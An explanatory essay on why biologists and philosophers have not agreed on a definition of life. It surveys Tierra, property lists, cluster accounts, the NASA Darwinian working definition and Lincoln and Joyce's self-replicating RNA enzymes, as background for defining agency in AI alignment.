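# The unresolved definition of life, and what it suggests about defining agency

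## What a definition of life was meant to settle

Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often need to say which systems are agents. An agent is roughly something that can act towards goals, but researchers disagree about what else is required. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposed a formal causal test for whether a system is an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI systems that act with some independence, still relies on a loose list of properties because no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted.

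Life is an older concept than agency, and biologists and philosophers have been trying to define it for much longer. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), the modern discussion of agency inherits the question of what distinguishes the living from the non-living. The attempts to define life are therefore some evidence about whether attempts to define agency will end in agreement. How good that evidence is depends on why the attempts to define life went as they did.

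Attempts to define life have not yet led to agreement. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, compiled more than 100 definitions from earlier lists and later papers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* puts the number of competing definitions at perhaps thousands, with no consensus in sight. More recently, Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether a language model could be alive, and began by noting that there is still no agreed definition of life.

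### Artificial life and Tierra

For a long time most biologists managed without a definition of life. In *The Nature of Life*, Bedau (1996) remarked that biologists tended to ignore the question of what life is because they thought it too philosophical, while philosophers tended to ignore it because they thought it too scientific. Bedau credited the revival of the question to artificial life, then a new field, which studies life by building lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. The field's first workshop was held in September 1987 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where about 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and others compared their models of flocks, plants, ecosystems and self-copying machines.

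Christopher Langton, the organiser, had coined the field's name the year before. He later restated the reasoning behind the field in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*. Biology is in principle the study of all life, but biologists have only had carbon-based life on Earth to study, and it is very hard to derive a general theory from one example. Organisms with some other chemistry are unlikely to turn up soon. Langton concluded that researchers would have to make the other examples themselves, and so place "life-as-we-know-it" within a larger picture of "life-as-it-could-be". The method was to work upwards from many simple parts that follow local rules. In Craig Reynolds's well-known simulation, each bird follows a few rules about its neighbours and about obstacles, and the birds flock even though no rule describes the flock.

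A program like that can teach something about flocks even if no one thinks the simulated birds are alive. In weak artificial life, such programs are only models. Strong artificial life is the claim that a computer program or robot could itself be alive. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, traces this claim to Langton's 1986 statement that the aim was to build models so lifelike that they "cease to be models of life and become examples of life themselves".

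Steen Rasmussen argued for the strong claim at the second workshop, and Rennard sets out the argument. Its premises are that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, that life is a physical process, and that there are criteria for telling living things from non-living ones. Rasmussen held that anyone who accepts these premises must accept that there could be life in a computer. Most critics attack the step from simulating a thing to being that thing, arguing that a representation is never equivalent to what it represents, or that life needs a chemical body. But the premise about criteria matters just as much, because without agreed criteria nobody could tell whether the computer held life or only a very good model of it.

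The field's most famous candidate is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its memory could hold 60,000 instructions. Ray placed in it a single program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The copies soon filled the memory and competed for space and for processor time, which Ray treated as the counterpart of energy. Once memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly old or error-prone ones. Random changes to single bits made some copies differ from their parents.

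Ray wrote no parasites, but they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind began with a single altered bit. The ancestral program measured its length by finding a marker at its end. The altered bit turned a marker in the middle into a duplicate of the end marker, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra can run one another's code, though they cannot overwrite it, so the offspring used the copying routine of any full-length program near enough to find. Some later programs resisted parasites, some parasites evaded this resistance, and "hyper-parasites" captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves.

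Ray's stated intent was "to synthesize rather than simulate life", which is the strong claim. He saw that the claim needed a definition of life that did not require carbon, and he doubted that people would ever agree on one, so he stated his own. He counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new adaptations. He reported that Tierra's programs were doing both. Someone who accepts his definition may dispute that report, but anyone who thinks living things must be made of chemicals has no reason to accept the definition.

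### Kinds of definition

Ray offered a stipulative definition, one that fixes the meaning of a term by decree. Geometers define a circle this way, and their definition can have no counterexamples, because only what fits it counts as a circle. The method is less useful outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of stipulating that swans are white birds with long necks, which makes storks swans and excludes the black swans of Australia. Nobody who already had swans in mind would accept that definition.

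Philosophers usually want a theoretical definition, which gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if nothing can belong to the category without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough to belong. The textbook example defines "bachelor" as an unmarried male. Being unmarried is necessary, but baby boys and male dogs are unmarried males too, so the two conditions are not together sufficient. The definition therefore has the wrong extension, which is the set of things it covers. Even one imagined counterexample is enough to refute a theoretical definition.

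Langton ran into the same difficulty with the dictionary definition of life, which mentions metabolism, growth, reproduction and response to stimuli. A feature can be universal among organisms, and even necessary for life, without being sufficient. Even if every living thing does all of this, a machine that does it is not necessarily alive, just as a black object is not necessarily a raven even if all ravens are black.

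Life is also harder to define than "bachelor" because people are less sure which things the word covers. They know which men are bachelors before they try to define the word, so they can check a definition against known cases. *The Meaning of 'Life'* (2025) describes elephants and oak trees as surely alive, but viruses, plasmids (small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria) and prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) as more questionable. The essay gives this lack of agreement about which things are alive as one reason to doubt that any set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for life.

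Scientists often settle for a working, or operational, definition, which is adopted to guide a practical task and may have exceptions. For example, after decades of debate, physicians adopted whole-brain death as their criterion for death because it served their purposes, without discovering any new fact. NASA's definition of life, which centres on Darwinian evolution, is also a working definition. An exception that would refute a theoretical definition may not matter for a working one if it seldom comes up in the task. Many disputes over the definition of life are hard to judge because the people who propose definitions often leave it unclear which kind they mean.

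A definition of life was also meant to help settle whether life is a natural kind, a grouping that reflects how the world is divided and not only our interests. Water is the standard example of a natural kind, because its molecular structure, H2O, explains why it boils at 100 degrees Celsius and has many of its other properties. Weeds are not a natural kind, since what they have in common is mainly that gardeners do not want them. *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (Machery, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of definition that correspond to this difference. A classificatory definition only has to sort members from non-members. A causal definition must also name the properties that explain why the members are as they are, as H2O does for water.

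Most researchers assume that life is a natural kind. If they are right, there should be a causal definition to discover. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Rennard quotes, acknowledged that "life" might instead refer to "a rag-bag of items with no fundamental unity". In that case people could still sort things into living and non-living, but they would be choosing where to draw the line.

### Three jobs for a definition

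Researchers in artificial life, astrobiology (the search for life beyond Earth), synthetic biology, and the study of how life began all wanted a definition of life at about the same time. Machery sorted their reasons into three kinds before arguing that researchers should stop trying to define it.

One purpose of a definition of life was to decide borderline cases. Synthetic biologists build chemical systems simpler than any bacterium and want to know when such a system becomes alive. People who study life's origin face the same question about the ancestors of the first cells. Opinion on cases like these is not firm. Koh and Ling cite an introductory microbiology course in which students debated whether viruses are alive, and 79 per cent of them changed their minds between the start and the end, compared with 25 per cent when the same students debated childhood immunisation.

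Researchers also wanted a definition to separate the essential features of life from the merely typical ones. Every organism examined so far is made of carbon compounds and has a body. These features may be necessary for life, or they may be accidents of its history on one planet. Examining more species does not help much, because all known life descends from a common ancestor and species may share a feature only because they inherited it. Ray called this a "sample size of one". Separating essential features from typical ones is the most demanding of the jobs because it requires something close to a causal definition. A definition that only had to sort known organisms from known rocks could rely on features that have nothing to do with why organisms are alive.

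A definition was also meant to guide researchers in what to look for, or what to build. Bedau argued that we can search for life elsewhere only if we already have a conception of what life is. When NASA sent the Viking landers to Mars in 1975, it equipped them to look for signs of microbial metabolism, which meant deciding beforehand which feature of life would count. One experiment gave the result its designers had taken as a sign of life, but this did not fit the other instruments' results, and scientists judged it inconclusive.

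Laboratory work offers plainer cases of a definition steering research. Machery recounts that in 1998 Luther and colleagues, who were trying to make molecules that copy themselves, adopted a Darwinian definition of life and inferred from it that their molecules ought to multiply exponentially. Hintze compared five families of definition, then tested language models against only the Darwinian one. That turned a vague question into experiments on whether a model can produce offspring that reproduce in turn, and whether those offspring inherit its variations. A working definition may be enough for this sort of guidance, since Hintze's experiments would be informative about language models even to a reader who rejects the Darwinian account of life.

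### Six test cases

A small set of examples recurs in the literature, and six of them are enough to show where the main definitions differ.

- A mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, eats, grows and heals like any other animal but is almost always sterile.
- A virus consists of genetic material in a protein coat. It has no metabolism of its own and multiplies only by means of the machinery of a cell it has infected.
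- A candle flame draws in fuel and oxygen and gives off heat, and it keeps roughly the same shape although the matter in it is always changing.
- A growing crystal adds molecules to its surface in the pattern already there, and a fragment of it can start another crystal.
- A self-copying program in Tierra reproduces, mutates and competes with others, all inside a computer that people built and keep running.
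- A market economy keeps adjusting to circumstances that nobody foresaw, through the actions of people who are themselves alive.

Nearly everyone would call the mule alive, and hardly anyone would say so of the flame, the crystal or the market. A definition that departs from these judgements needs a justification. Some biologists hold that viruses are alive, others hold that they are not, and a third group counts a virus as alive only inside an infected cell and as a kind of seed the rest of the time. Researchers also disagree about digital organisms such as the Tierran program. Since the virus and the program have no agreed classification, a definition would have to supply one.

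People disagree about how much weight a definition of life should give to settled judgments about what is alive. Bedau wanted to know what life is rather than what people think it is, and he would let a definition overrule common opinion about a particular case if it explained enough about living things in general.

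## Lists of properties and family resemblance

Most people first meet a definition of life as a list in a biology textbook. Lumen Learning's open textbook lists seven properties that together "serve to define life": order, response to the environment, reproduction, growth and development, regulation, homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady) and energy processing. Neil Campbell's *Biology*, whose list is reproduced in *The Properties of Life*, also has seven. Six match Lumen's, but Campbell includes evolutionary adaptation instead of regulation, so even two nearly identical lists differ over whether evolution belongs in the definition.

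### What the lists contain

Biologists' own lists vary more. Bedau (1998), in *Four Puzzles about Life*, took the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's list of 1982 as representative and influential. It has eight hallmarks:

- Living systems have an enormously complex and adaptive organisation at every level.
- Organisms consist of a chemically unique set of large molecules.
- The important phenomena in living systems are mainly qualitative, not quantitative.
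- Living systems consist of highly variable groups of unique individuals.
- Organisms have genetic programs, produced by evolution, that enable them to carry out "teleonomic" (goal-directed) activities.
- Common descent defines the classes of organisms.
- Organisms are the product of natural selection.
- Living processes are especially unpredictable.

The list has no separate entry for metabolism or reproduction. It describes life on Earth well, but the item about molecules would exclude a Tierran program no matter what the program did. Mayr also revised the list later. The version in *This Is Biology* keeps organisation, chemistry, evolved programs and goal-directedness, and adds regulatory mechanisms, a life cycle, a limited size range and being an open system.

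Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, wanted a list that could also apply to machines and software. Their list also has eight items: life is a pattern rather than a specific piece of matter, it reproduces itself, it stores a description of itself, it has a metabolism, it interacts functionally with its environment, its parts depend on one another, it is stable under small disturbances, and it can evolve. They considered adding growth but left it out because mountains, crystals, rust and garbage dumps grow, while many mature organisms do not.

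Other authors listed only two or three properties, and Bedau collected several of these lists. The biologist Jacques Monod listed purposeful behaviour, autonomous morphogenesis (an organism's form develops from within) and reproductive invariance (it passes its organisation on unchanged). Farmer and Belin objected that purposeful behaviour is as difficult to define as life itself. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, listed self-reproduction, genetics and evolution, and metabolism. Bernd-Olaf Küppers's list is almost the same, with mutability in place of evolution. John Maynard Smith required only metabolism and parts with functions, and Ray required only self-replication and open-ended evolution.

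No item appears in all seven of these lists. Reproduction and evolution each appear in five, counting near-equivalents such as Monod's invariance and Küppers's mutability. Metabolism and some notion of function or purpose each appear in four. A few items, such as Mayr's unpredictability and Farmer and Belin's stability under disturbance, appear only once. The lists overlap a good deal, but the two shortest, Ray's and Maynard Smith's, share no items.

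### Two ways to read a list

On a strict reading, a thing is alive only if it has every property on the list. This makes the list a theoretical definition. Bedau thought Monod, Crick, Ray and Mayr meant their lists roughly this way.

In *The problem of defining life*, Abbott and Persson use a typical textbook list to point out a difficulty with the strict reading. Energy use, growth, reproduction and homeostasis are things an individual organism does, but only populations undergo evolutionary adaptation. Since a population cannot develop from an embryo, the whole list does not sensibly apply to anything.

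The alternative is to read the list as a property cluster, a set of features that tend to occur together, none of which is required. A thing counts as alive if it has enough of them. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games. No single feature is common to all games and absent from everything else, but games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Solitaire, for example, is a game even though most games need more than one player. Farmer and Belin took this view of life because they thought any single property would either include many non-living systems or exclude things that seem to be alive.

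Scoring three of the test cases on Farmer and Belin's list shows most clearly how the readings differ. Several of the scores below are debatable.

| Property | Mule | Candle flame | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pattern, not a specific piece of matter | yes | yes | yes |
| Reproduces, or has relatives that do | yes | yes | yes |
| Stores a description of itself | yes | no | yes |
| Has a metabolism | yes | yes | no |
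| Responds to its environment and controls its internal one | yes | no | no |
| Has parts that depend on one another | yes | no | yes |
| Is stable under small disturbances | yes | yes | yes |
| Can evolve, as a lineage | no | no | yes |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 6 |

Under a strict reading of the list, none of the three is alive. The mule fails on evolution because it founds no lineage. It would also fail on reproduction, but Farmer and Belin allowed for reproduction "in some related organism" and explained in brackets that mules are alive but cannot reproduce. They already considered mules alive and adjusted the item to fit. With a similar allowance on evolution, the mule would meet that requirement too, since horses and donkeys evolve.

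If the list is read as a cluster, which things count as alive depends on how many of the properties are required. If four are enough, the mule, the virus and the flame are all alive. If five are required, only the mule and the virus are alive, and if seven are required, only the mule is.

Weights matter just as much. If metabolism counts three times as much as any other property, the mule has nine points and the flame and the virus have six each, so no threshold can include the virus and exclude the flame. If evolution counts triple instead, the virus scores eight and the mule seven, which makes the virus the better example of a living thing.

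The choice of items can cause even worse errors. The dictionary definition that Langton criticised lists metabolism, growth, reproduction and response to stimuli. A flame arguably meets all four criteria, since it consumes fuel, spreads, lights other flames and leans away from a draught. A mule meets only three, because it is normally sterile.

Cluster concepts can still be useful, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a concept based on similarity needs an account of which similarities matter, how much, and why. Without one, people who disagree about whether viruses are alive can each weight the similarities to get the answer they already favoured.

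### What clusters explain and what they leave out

The main argument for cluster accounts is that they explain why life has borderline cases. If being alive means having enough of a loose set of features, some things will have about half of them, and it is unsurprising that biologists disagree about those. Under a strict definition, every borderline case has to be resolved. Cluster accounts also fit the origin of life better, because the first cells presumably acquired their features over a long period, and a cluster account does not require a moment when the last feature arrived and life began.

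Farmer and Belin also treated life as a matter of degree, with some things more alive than others. Their example was a computer virus of the kind that spread on floppy disks in the 1980s. It copies itself, stores its own description, uses the host computer's energy much as a biological virus uses a cell's, and stops working if someone erases part of its program. They thought it satisfied every item on their list except perhaps the last two, because it tolerated only small disturbances and evolved mainly through changes made by human programmers. They concluded that computer viruses were not fully alive, but that future ones might be as alive as biological viruses.

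*Is Life Binary or Gradual?* proposes measuring degrees of life by running text-mining software over a large body of scientific articles and recording how strongly each theme, such as a particular biological function, is associated with each entity. Each entity gets a "lifeness signature", a set of scores on many dimensions instead of a single yes or no. This avoids asking one person to fill in a table like the one above. But it assumes that what scientists write about an entity is the best guide to what the entity can do, and scientists may write about a topic for other reasons.

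Bedau accepted that clusters explain borderline cases well, but he objected that they make life look arbitrary, or at least mysterious, because they do not explain why these particular features go together. He compared such a list to a medical syndrome, a set of symptoms that occur together with no known underlying cause. Doctors who notice a syndrome look for its cause, and sometimes they find one. Bedau thought people who study life should do the same, and fall back on a cluster only after every more unified account had failed.

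The objection applies equally to strict lists. Bedau argued in 1998 that Mayr's hallmarks are puzzling because they are so varied and because non-living things can have each of them separately. He thought something should explain why they coexist in organisms, and he proposed supple adaptation, the continuing production of new kinds of adaptive response.

The philosopher Richard Boyd had already developed a theory of natural kinds that offers a reply. In Boyd's account, a kind can be real without an essence if its members share a cluster of properties and something in the world keeps those properties together. Either having one property makes the others more likely, or an underlying mechanism maintains them all. Boyd called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. Biological species are the usual example. No trait belongs to all tigers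 and only tigers, but interbreeding and shared ancestry keep tigers similar.

Diéguez argued in *¿Es la vida un género natural?* that life could easily count as a natural kind in this sense. Some of the features would support each other, since metabolism supplies the energy for reproduction, and reproduction with slight errors in a stored description makes evolution possible.

Defenders of clusters can answer the charge of arbitrariness this way, but only by accepting most of what Bedau asked for, because a homeostatic cluster is a syndrome whose cause somebody has found, or at least has reason to expect. Nobody has identified a single mechanism for life as a whole, and bacteria, oak trees and elephants are so different that there may not be one. The philosopher Matthew Slater proposed dropping the mechanism and requiring only that the cluster be stable, so that a thing with some of the properties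 probably has the rest. This requirement is easier to satisfy but leaves the syndrome unexplained, though a defender of clusters may be content to leave the explanation to biologists rather than require it of a definition.

### Testing whether the features cluster

The philosopher Robert Pennock called life "a cluster concept with fuzzy boundaries". *Salient semantics* objects that it is premature to draw conclusions about the concept's structure without empirical evidence, and describes an experiment by Beisbart and Reuter that provides some. They asked 102 laypeople to name up to three features that are characteristic of living beings or distinguish them from non-living things. Growth was the most common answer, at 47 per cent, followed by breathing at 46, reproduction at 35 and nutrition at 31. No feature appeared on even half of the lists, as one would expect of a cluster concept. But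 the limit of three answers forces people to leave out features, including some they might consider essential. The experiment also concerns the folk concept of life, the everyday notion behind people's judgements, and Farmer and Belin rejected growth, the feature participants named most often.

In a 2026 study, Abbott and Persson, a biologist and a philosopher at Lund University, scored things against about 30 criteria for life, which they gathered from textbooks and research papers. They kept similar criteria separate when the difference might matter. For instance, they counted "evolves", "adapts to the environment" and "natural selection" as three criteria, because a population can evolve by chance without adapting.

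They then chose 32 entities, deliberately including some that are hard to classify. Seventeen were organisms, such as humans, mice, zebrafish, yeast, thale cress, the gut bacterium *E. coli* and two bacteria that live only inside other cells. Eight are usually considered non-living: clay crystals, snowflakes, colloids, liposomes (tiny bubbles of fatty membrane), prions, ribozymes (RNA molecules that speed up reactions), transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome) and memes. The remaining seven were ambiguous: a DNA virus, an RNA virus, a virophage (a virus that infects other viruses), a viroid (an infectious loop of RNA), sperm, red blood cells and plastids (plant-cell components such as chloroplasts).

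Abbott and Persson scored each entity 1 or 0 on each criterion, which took some judgement. They had to decide whether a bacterium has purposes, and whether genes control the development of a red blood cell, which needs genes to mature but has none afterwards.

The main analysis used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar entities into small groups, then joins those into larger ones, without using information about which entities people consider alive. It produced two large groups. One contained all 17 organisms, along with the sperm, red blood cells and plastids, and the other contained all eight non-living things, along with the viruses and the viroid. So the criteria do occur together as a cluster view predicts, at least in this sample. But sperm and red blood cells met 14 or 15 criteria and viruses met 12 or 13, and it would be odd to rest the status of viruses on a difference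 of one or two.

A principal components analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which the entities differ, gave a similar result. The largest dimension accounted for 55 per cent of the variation and was roughly a count of how many criteria an entity met. The next accounted for 14 per cent. Abbott and Persson found it hard to interpret, but suggested it might separate criteria for reproduction and evolution from those for metabolism and homeostasis.

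They also tested whether the criteria could predict the usual classification, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combination of criteria that best separates two groups. With the seven ambiguous entities labelled non-living, feeding and homeostasis were enough to classify all 32 entities correctly. With the same seven labelled living, the model classified only 14 correctly, fewer than the 24 it would have got right by calling everything alive. This poor result may be partly due to the method, since the model had more than 20 variables and only 32 cases. Still, the contrast shows how much the classification depends on seven labels that biologists dispute.

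The best individual criteria also depended on how the ambiguous cases were labelled. When these cases counted as living, genes, chromosomes and enzymes were among the strongest predictors. When the cases counted as non-living, feeding and homeostasis ranked highest, and nucleic acids fell from fourth place to eighteenth. Only enzymes, movement and autocatalytic cycles (sets of reactions that produce their own catalysts) were in the top five both times.

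Order, mutation, adaptation to the environment, natural selection and reproduction in the broad sense, with or without help, did badly under both labellings. Someone looking for unfamiliar life would want to use these general criteria, since an alien organism or a robot might well reproduce and adapt without having chromosomes. But they are general enough to fit some non-living things too, such as prions and transposons, which reproduce in a sense. Many of the criteria that did well, such as genes, enzymes and cells, did so because they describe the machinery of life on Earth. Abbott and Persson concluded that a list that works for known organisms is unlikely to help much in recognising new ones.

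Their data only partly support this. Feeding and homeostasis are not tied to any particular chemistry, and under one labelling they predicted every case. They might have done worse with a candle flame, which arguably feeds, but the 32 entities did not include one. The sample also had no digital organisms or robots, so the study did not test the claim about new forms of life, which is inferred from how general the criteria are. Abbott and Persson call their results preliminary and suggest adding hypothetical organisms in later rounds and revising the criteria and scoring each time.

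## The Darwinian working definition and replication-first views

Most lists of life's properties include evolution as one of several. The best-known short definition makes it central, describing life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Darwinian evolution happens when things reproduce, their offspring resemble them with small differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring they have in turn.

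Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who studies the origin of life, argued that Darwinian evolution accounts for most of the other properties in textbook lists. Copying needs energy, so anything that evolves must have some kind of metabolism. Movement, compartments and photosynthesis are evolved adaptations. If Joyce is right, the listed properties occur together because one process gave rise to them, which is the kind of explanation Bedau thought the lists lacked.

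### The NASA working group

The definition came from the Exobiology Discipline Working Group, a panel of 12 scientists who advised John Rummel, the manager of NASA's exobiology programme. *Forming a Definition for Life* (Mullen, 2013) includes an account by Joyce, who was a member. Rummel had asked the panel for a plan for the field. Around 1992 the members noticed that they kept talking about finding life, making it and explaining its origin without having said what it was. They thought a rigorous definition was impossible, because "life" is a popular term, not a scientific one, and they doubted that defining it was their job. But they wanted to know what they were talking about, so they discussed it in the sessions and over dinner. Joyce thinks he suggested the words "self-sustaining chemical system". Nobody voted on the result. The plan, an internal document, equated the emergence of such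 a system with the origin of life but did not call this a definition.

The phrase became public in 1994, when Joyce mentioned it in the foreword to *Origins of Life: The Central Concepts*, a collection of classic papers. Other researchers could not cite the plan, so they cited the foreword, and many came to think that Joyce had written the definition himself. In *Life doesn't have to be biological*, Walker corrects this mistake and adds that the definition is not an official NASA one. According to Joyce, NASA does not use it to award grants or choose instruments for its missions.

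The main idea is older than the panel. In 1970 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote an encyclopaedia article on life that catalogued physiological, metabolic, biochemical, genetic and thermodynamic definitions (Cleland and Chyba, 2002, *Defining 'Life'*). The genetic definition counted as alive any system capable of evolution by natural selection. Sagan distrusted biochemical definitions because he thought they were prone to "Earth chauvinism", the habit of treating our own biochemistry as the only one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The panel's phrase is close to Sagan's genetic definition with "self-sustaining" and "chemical" added. The chemist Steven Benner told Flam (2012) that Sagan had some influence on the panel, and called the definition "very Saganesque". Joyce's account does not mention Sagan, so the evidence that the panel drew directly on him is Benner's remark and the similar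 wording.

### Replication-first views

The panel's definition is one of several that treat copying with heritable variation as the basic feature of life, from which all the others follow. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith gave one of the simplest versions. Besides the short list that Bedau collected, he proposed counting a population as alive if its members have multiplication, heredity and variation. Multiplication means that one entity can give rise to two, heredity means that offspring resemble their parents, and variation means that the resemblance is imperfect. Maynard Smith chose these properties because natural selection requires them and, once they are present, can produce complicated organisms. Edward Trifonov later reached nearly the same formula by counting the words in published definitions.

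A flame shows why Darwinian evolution requires heredity. One flame can light many others, and flames differ in size and colour. But these differences depend on the fuel and the air, so a candle burns the same way whether someone lit it with a match or a blowtorch. Because flames don't inherit their differences, selection can't accumulate them.

The physicist Chris Adami, who studies evolving computer programs, defined life as "information that can replicate itself". By his measure, a sequence carries more information when fewer sequences of the same length could do the same job, and a random string carries almost none. The definition does not mention molecules, so it can apply to a program in Tierra as easily as to a bacterium.

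If life is defined by evolution, then, as Cleland and Chyba point out, the origin of life and the origin of Darwinian evolution are the same event. This origin is hard to explain because modern cells need proteins to copy their DNA, and need DNA to specify their proteins. *Development of a Functionally Minimized Mutant of the R3C Ligase Ribozyme* describes how the discovery of ribozymes, which are made of RNA, suggested a solution. If RNA can speed up reactions as well as store information, an "RNA world" could have come before DNA and proteins.

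Modern cells contain traces of such a world. *Roles of dimeric intermediates in RNA-catalyzed rolling circle synthesis* cites the ribozymes that still take part in making proteins and the pieces of RNA that help enzymes in central metabolism. Supporters of metabolism-first origins think that networks of reactions came before self-copying molecules. Even self-copying molecules that evolved may not have been enough to start life, according to Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026).

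### The definition clause by clause

"Self-sustaining" causes the most confusion, because every organism needs food or energy from outside. Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, explains that the panelists only meant that life must not depend on an intelligent being, such as a gardener or keeper, to sustain it. Joyce instead takes the word to mean that all the information a system needs to evolve must be part of that system.

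Joyce wanted to exclude systems like the one Sol Spiegelman's group made in 1967, in which RNA from a virus replicated in a test tube. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that the researchers supplied the protein that copied the RNA. That protein had evolved elsewhere and could not evolve in the tube. Joyce calls such help "information for free". If the panel had left "self-sustaining" out of its definition, RNA copied in this way would count as alive.

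Joyce excludes viruses for the same reason, since a virus evolves only by using its host's machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same definition might include viruses, and gives parasites as a counterexample to the idea that life is self-sustaining. Many parasites are not a problem on Joyce's reading. A tapeworm, for example, takes food from its host but has its own genes for copying its DNA. A virus does not have everything it needs, but Joyce says that the virus and the host cell together form a system that does. This is reasonable, but whether something counts as alive then depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and the definition gives no rule for drawing it. Bacteria that live only inside other cells and have lost many of their genes would be hard to classify.

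The word "chemical" excludes Tierra's programs, however they behave. The panel discussed whether life could be "just bits in the aether", and its plan encouraged research on computer life to the extent that it helped the study of chemical life. Joyce's explanation for the restriction is that NASA did not expect to find supercomputers on Mars or Titan. That is a good practical reason for a space agency to focus on chemistry, but it is not a reason to think life must be chemical, so using the definition to argue against strong artificial life would assume the conclusion.

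Without "chemical", the definition would be close to Ray's, and people would at least argue about what Tierran programs do. A program might still not count as self-sustaining, because Ray wrote the ancestor, and neither the simulated processor nor the reaper can evolve. Ray could reply that the processor and reaper are the program's counterpart of the laws of physics, which do not evolve for bacteria either.

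The word "system" makes the definition apply to groups rather than individuals. Joyce says that the living system is the population, or even the whole ecology. Gizmodo's *Can These Seven Words Really Define All Life in the Universe?* uses the word to distinguish "life" from "living", giving the example of a blood cell, which is living tissue but is not life by itself. No single organism undergoes Darwinian evolution, so nothing would satisfy the definition if it applied to individuals.

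The panel wrote "capable of" so that a population could count as alive without being observed evolving. Without those words, a colony of dormant spores would not count as alive until it started reproducing again. But "capable" has no clear threshold. Joyce compares a system that evolved for 40 minutes and then vanished with one that evolved for 40 million years until an asteroid destroyed it. Some people, including Ray, would require open-ended evolution. Joyce thinks this is too strict, because a big enough impact would end life on Earth, and he prefers "broadly pluripotential", meaning able to adapt to a wide range of changes. His objection seems to misjudge Ray's requirement, which was that evolution keep producing new adaptations, not that it survive every disaster.

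Without "Darwinian evolution", the phrase would describe any chemical process that keeps itself going, including a forest fire. Joyce's reading of "self-sustaining" would also lose its meaning, since it refers to the information needed for evolution. Crystals are a harder case than fire because they have some heredity. Gizmodo quotes Benner and the physicist Paul Davies on sodium chlorate, whose atoms are arranged in either left-handed or right-handed spirals. New crystals seeded with powder from a ground-up crystal can inherit its handedness. A real crystal also has many defects, and describing them all would take more information than a human genome contains. But the new crystals do not copy the defects, so no variation builds up over generations.

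### Lincoln and Joyce's RNA enzymes

Joyce's own laboratory produced the best test of the definition. *Self-Sustained Replication of an RNA Enzyme* (Lincoln and Joyce, 2009) describes RNA molecules that copy each other without proteins. The researchers started with R3C, a ribozyme that joins two pieces of RNA. The laboratory had already designed pieces that formed another copy of the ribozyme when joined. That version took about 17 hours to double and doubled at most twice, because the pieces tended to stick to each other in an arrangement that did not react.

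The new design used two enzymes, E and E′, that build each other from four pieces:

- E joins A′ and B′ to make E′.
- E′ joins A and B to make E.

An enzyme recognises its pieces by base pairing, the same matching of bases that holds two strands of DNA together. A particular sequence in the pairing regions therefore passes from an enzyme to its partner and back.

The first pairs barely reproduced, so Lincoln and Joyce improved them by artificial selection. They randomised parts of the molecules, changing each position about 12 per cent of the time, and kept the variants that reacted fastest. Over six rounds they cut the time allowed for the reaction from two hours to 10 milliseconds. The improved enzymes doubled about once an hour at 42°C and multiplied more than 25-fold in five hours, until they ran out of pieces. Lincoln and Joyce then moved 4 per cent of the mixture into a fresh supply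 of pieces and let it grow again. Over 30 hours, six reactions in a row multiplied each enzyme more than 100-million-fold.

To see whether the system could evolve, the researchers made 12 pairs of enzymes, each with its own sequences in the pairing regions and a particular sequence in the catalytic region. They mixed all 12 pairs with the 48 kinds of pieces needed to build them. Occasionally an enzyme joined two pieces from different pairs, producing a recombinant that could also replicate. There were 132 possible recombinant pairs.

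The experiment ran for 100 hours, through 20 rounds of growth and dilution, with a total amplification of more than 10²⁵. Lincoln and Joyce then sequenced 100 molecules, and only seven had one of the original combinations. Three recombinants and their partners made up a third of the sample. One of the original enzymes grew faster than the most successful recombinant when each had only its own pieces, but selection favoured the recombinant because it grew faster in the full mixture, where the other pieces interfered with it less.

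This looks like Darwinian evolution in a chemical system, but Joyce told Scientific American, "This is not alive" (*Evolution in a Bottle*). None of the recombinants could do anything its ancestors could not. In a lecture the same year, *Self-sustained Evolution of RNA*, Joyce (2009) traced the limitation to the small number of possible sequences. Two regions with 12 versions each allow only 144 combinations, whereas a stretch of RNA with n freely varying letters has 4ⁿ possible sequences.

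Joyce (2012), in *Bit by Bit*, gave another reason, based on counting information. If a genetic molecule has n variable positions and each can hold any of x kinds of subunit, there are xⁿ possible sequences. When all are equally likely, each sequence carries log₂(xⁿ) bits of information, or two bits per position for RNA. Information from outside the system does not count. In the RNA enzymes, 12 base pairs can vary, giving at most 24 bits. Replication also depends on 30 fixed nucleotides, or 60 bits, that the experimenters supplied and that cannot mutate. By the same formula, the 144 combinations in the 2009 competition amount to only about seven bits. Joyce proposed that a system becomes a new form of life when it contains more heritable bits than it needed to get started.

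The bit count is a better test of whether something is a new form of life than of whether it is alive. In 2010 Craig Venter's group put a synthetic genome, copied almost entirely from an existing species, into a bacterial cell. Joyce did not count the result as a new form of life, but Benner said it was plainly alive. The bit count is therefore a weaker reason to deny that the RNA enzymes are alive than their failure to develop new functions.

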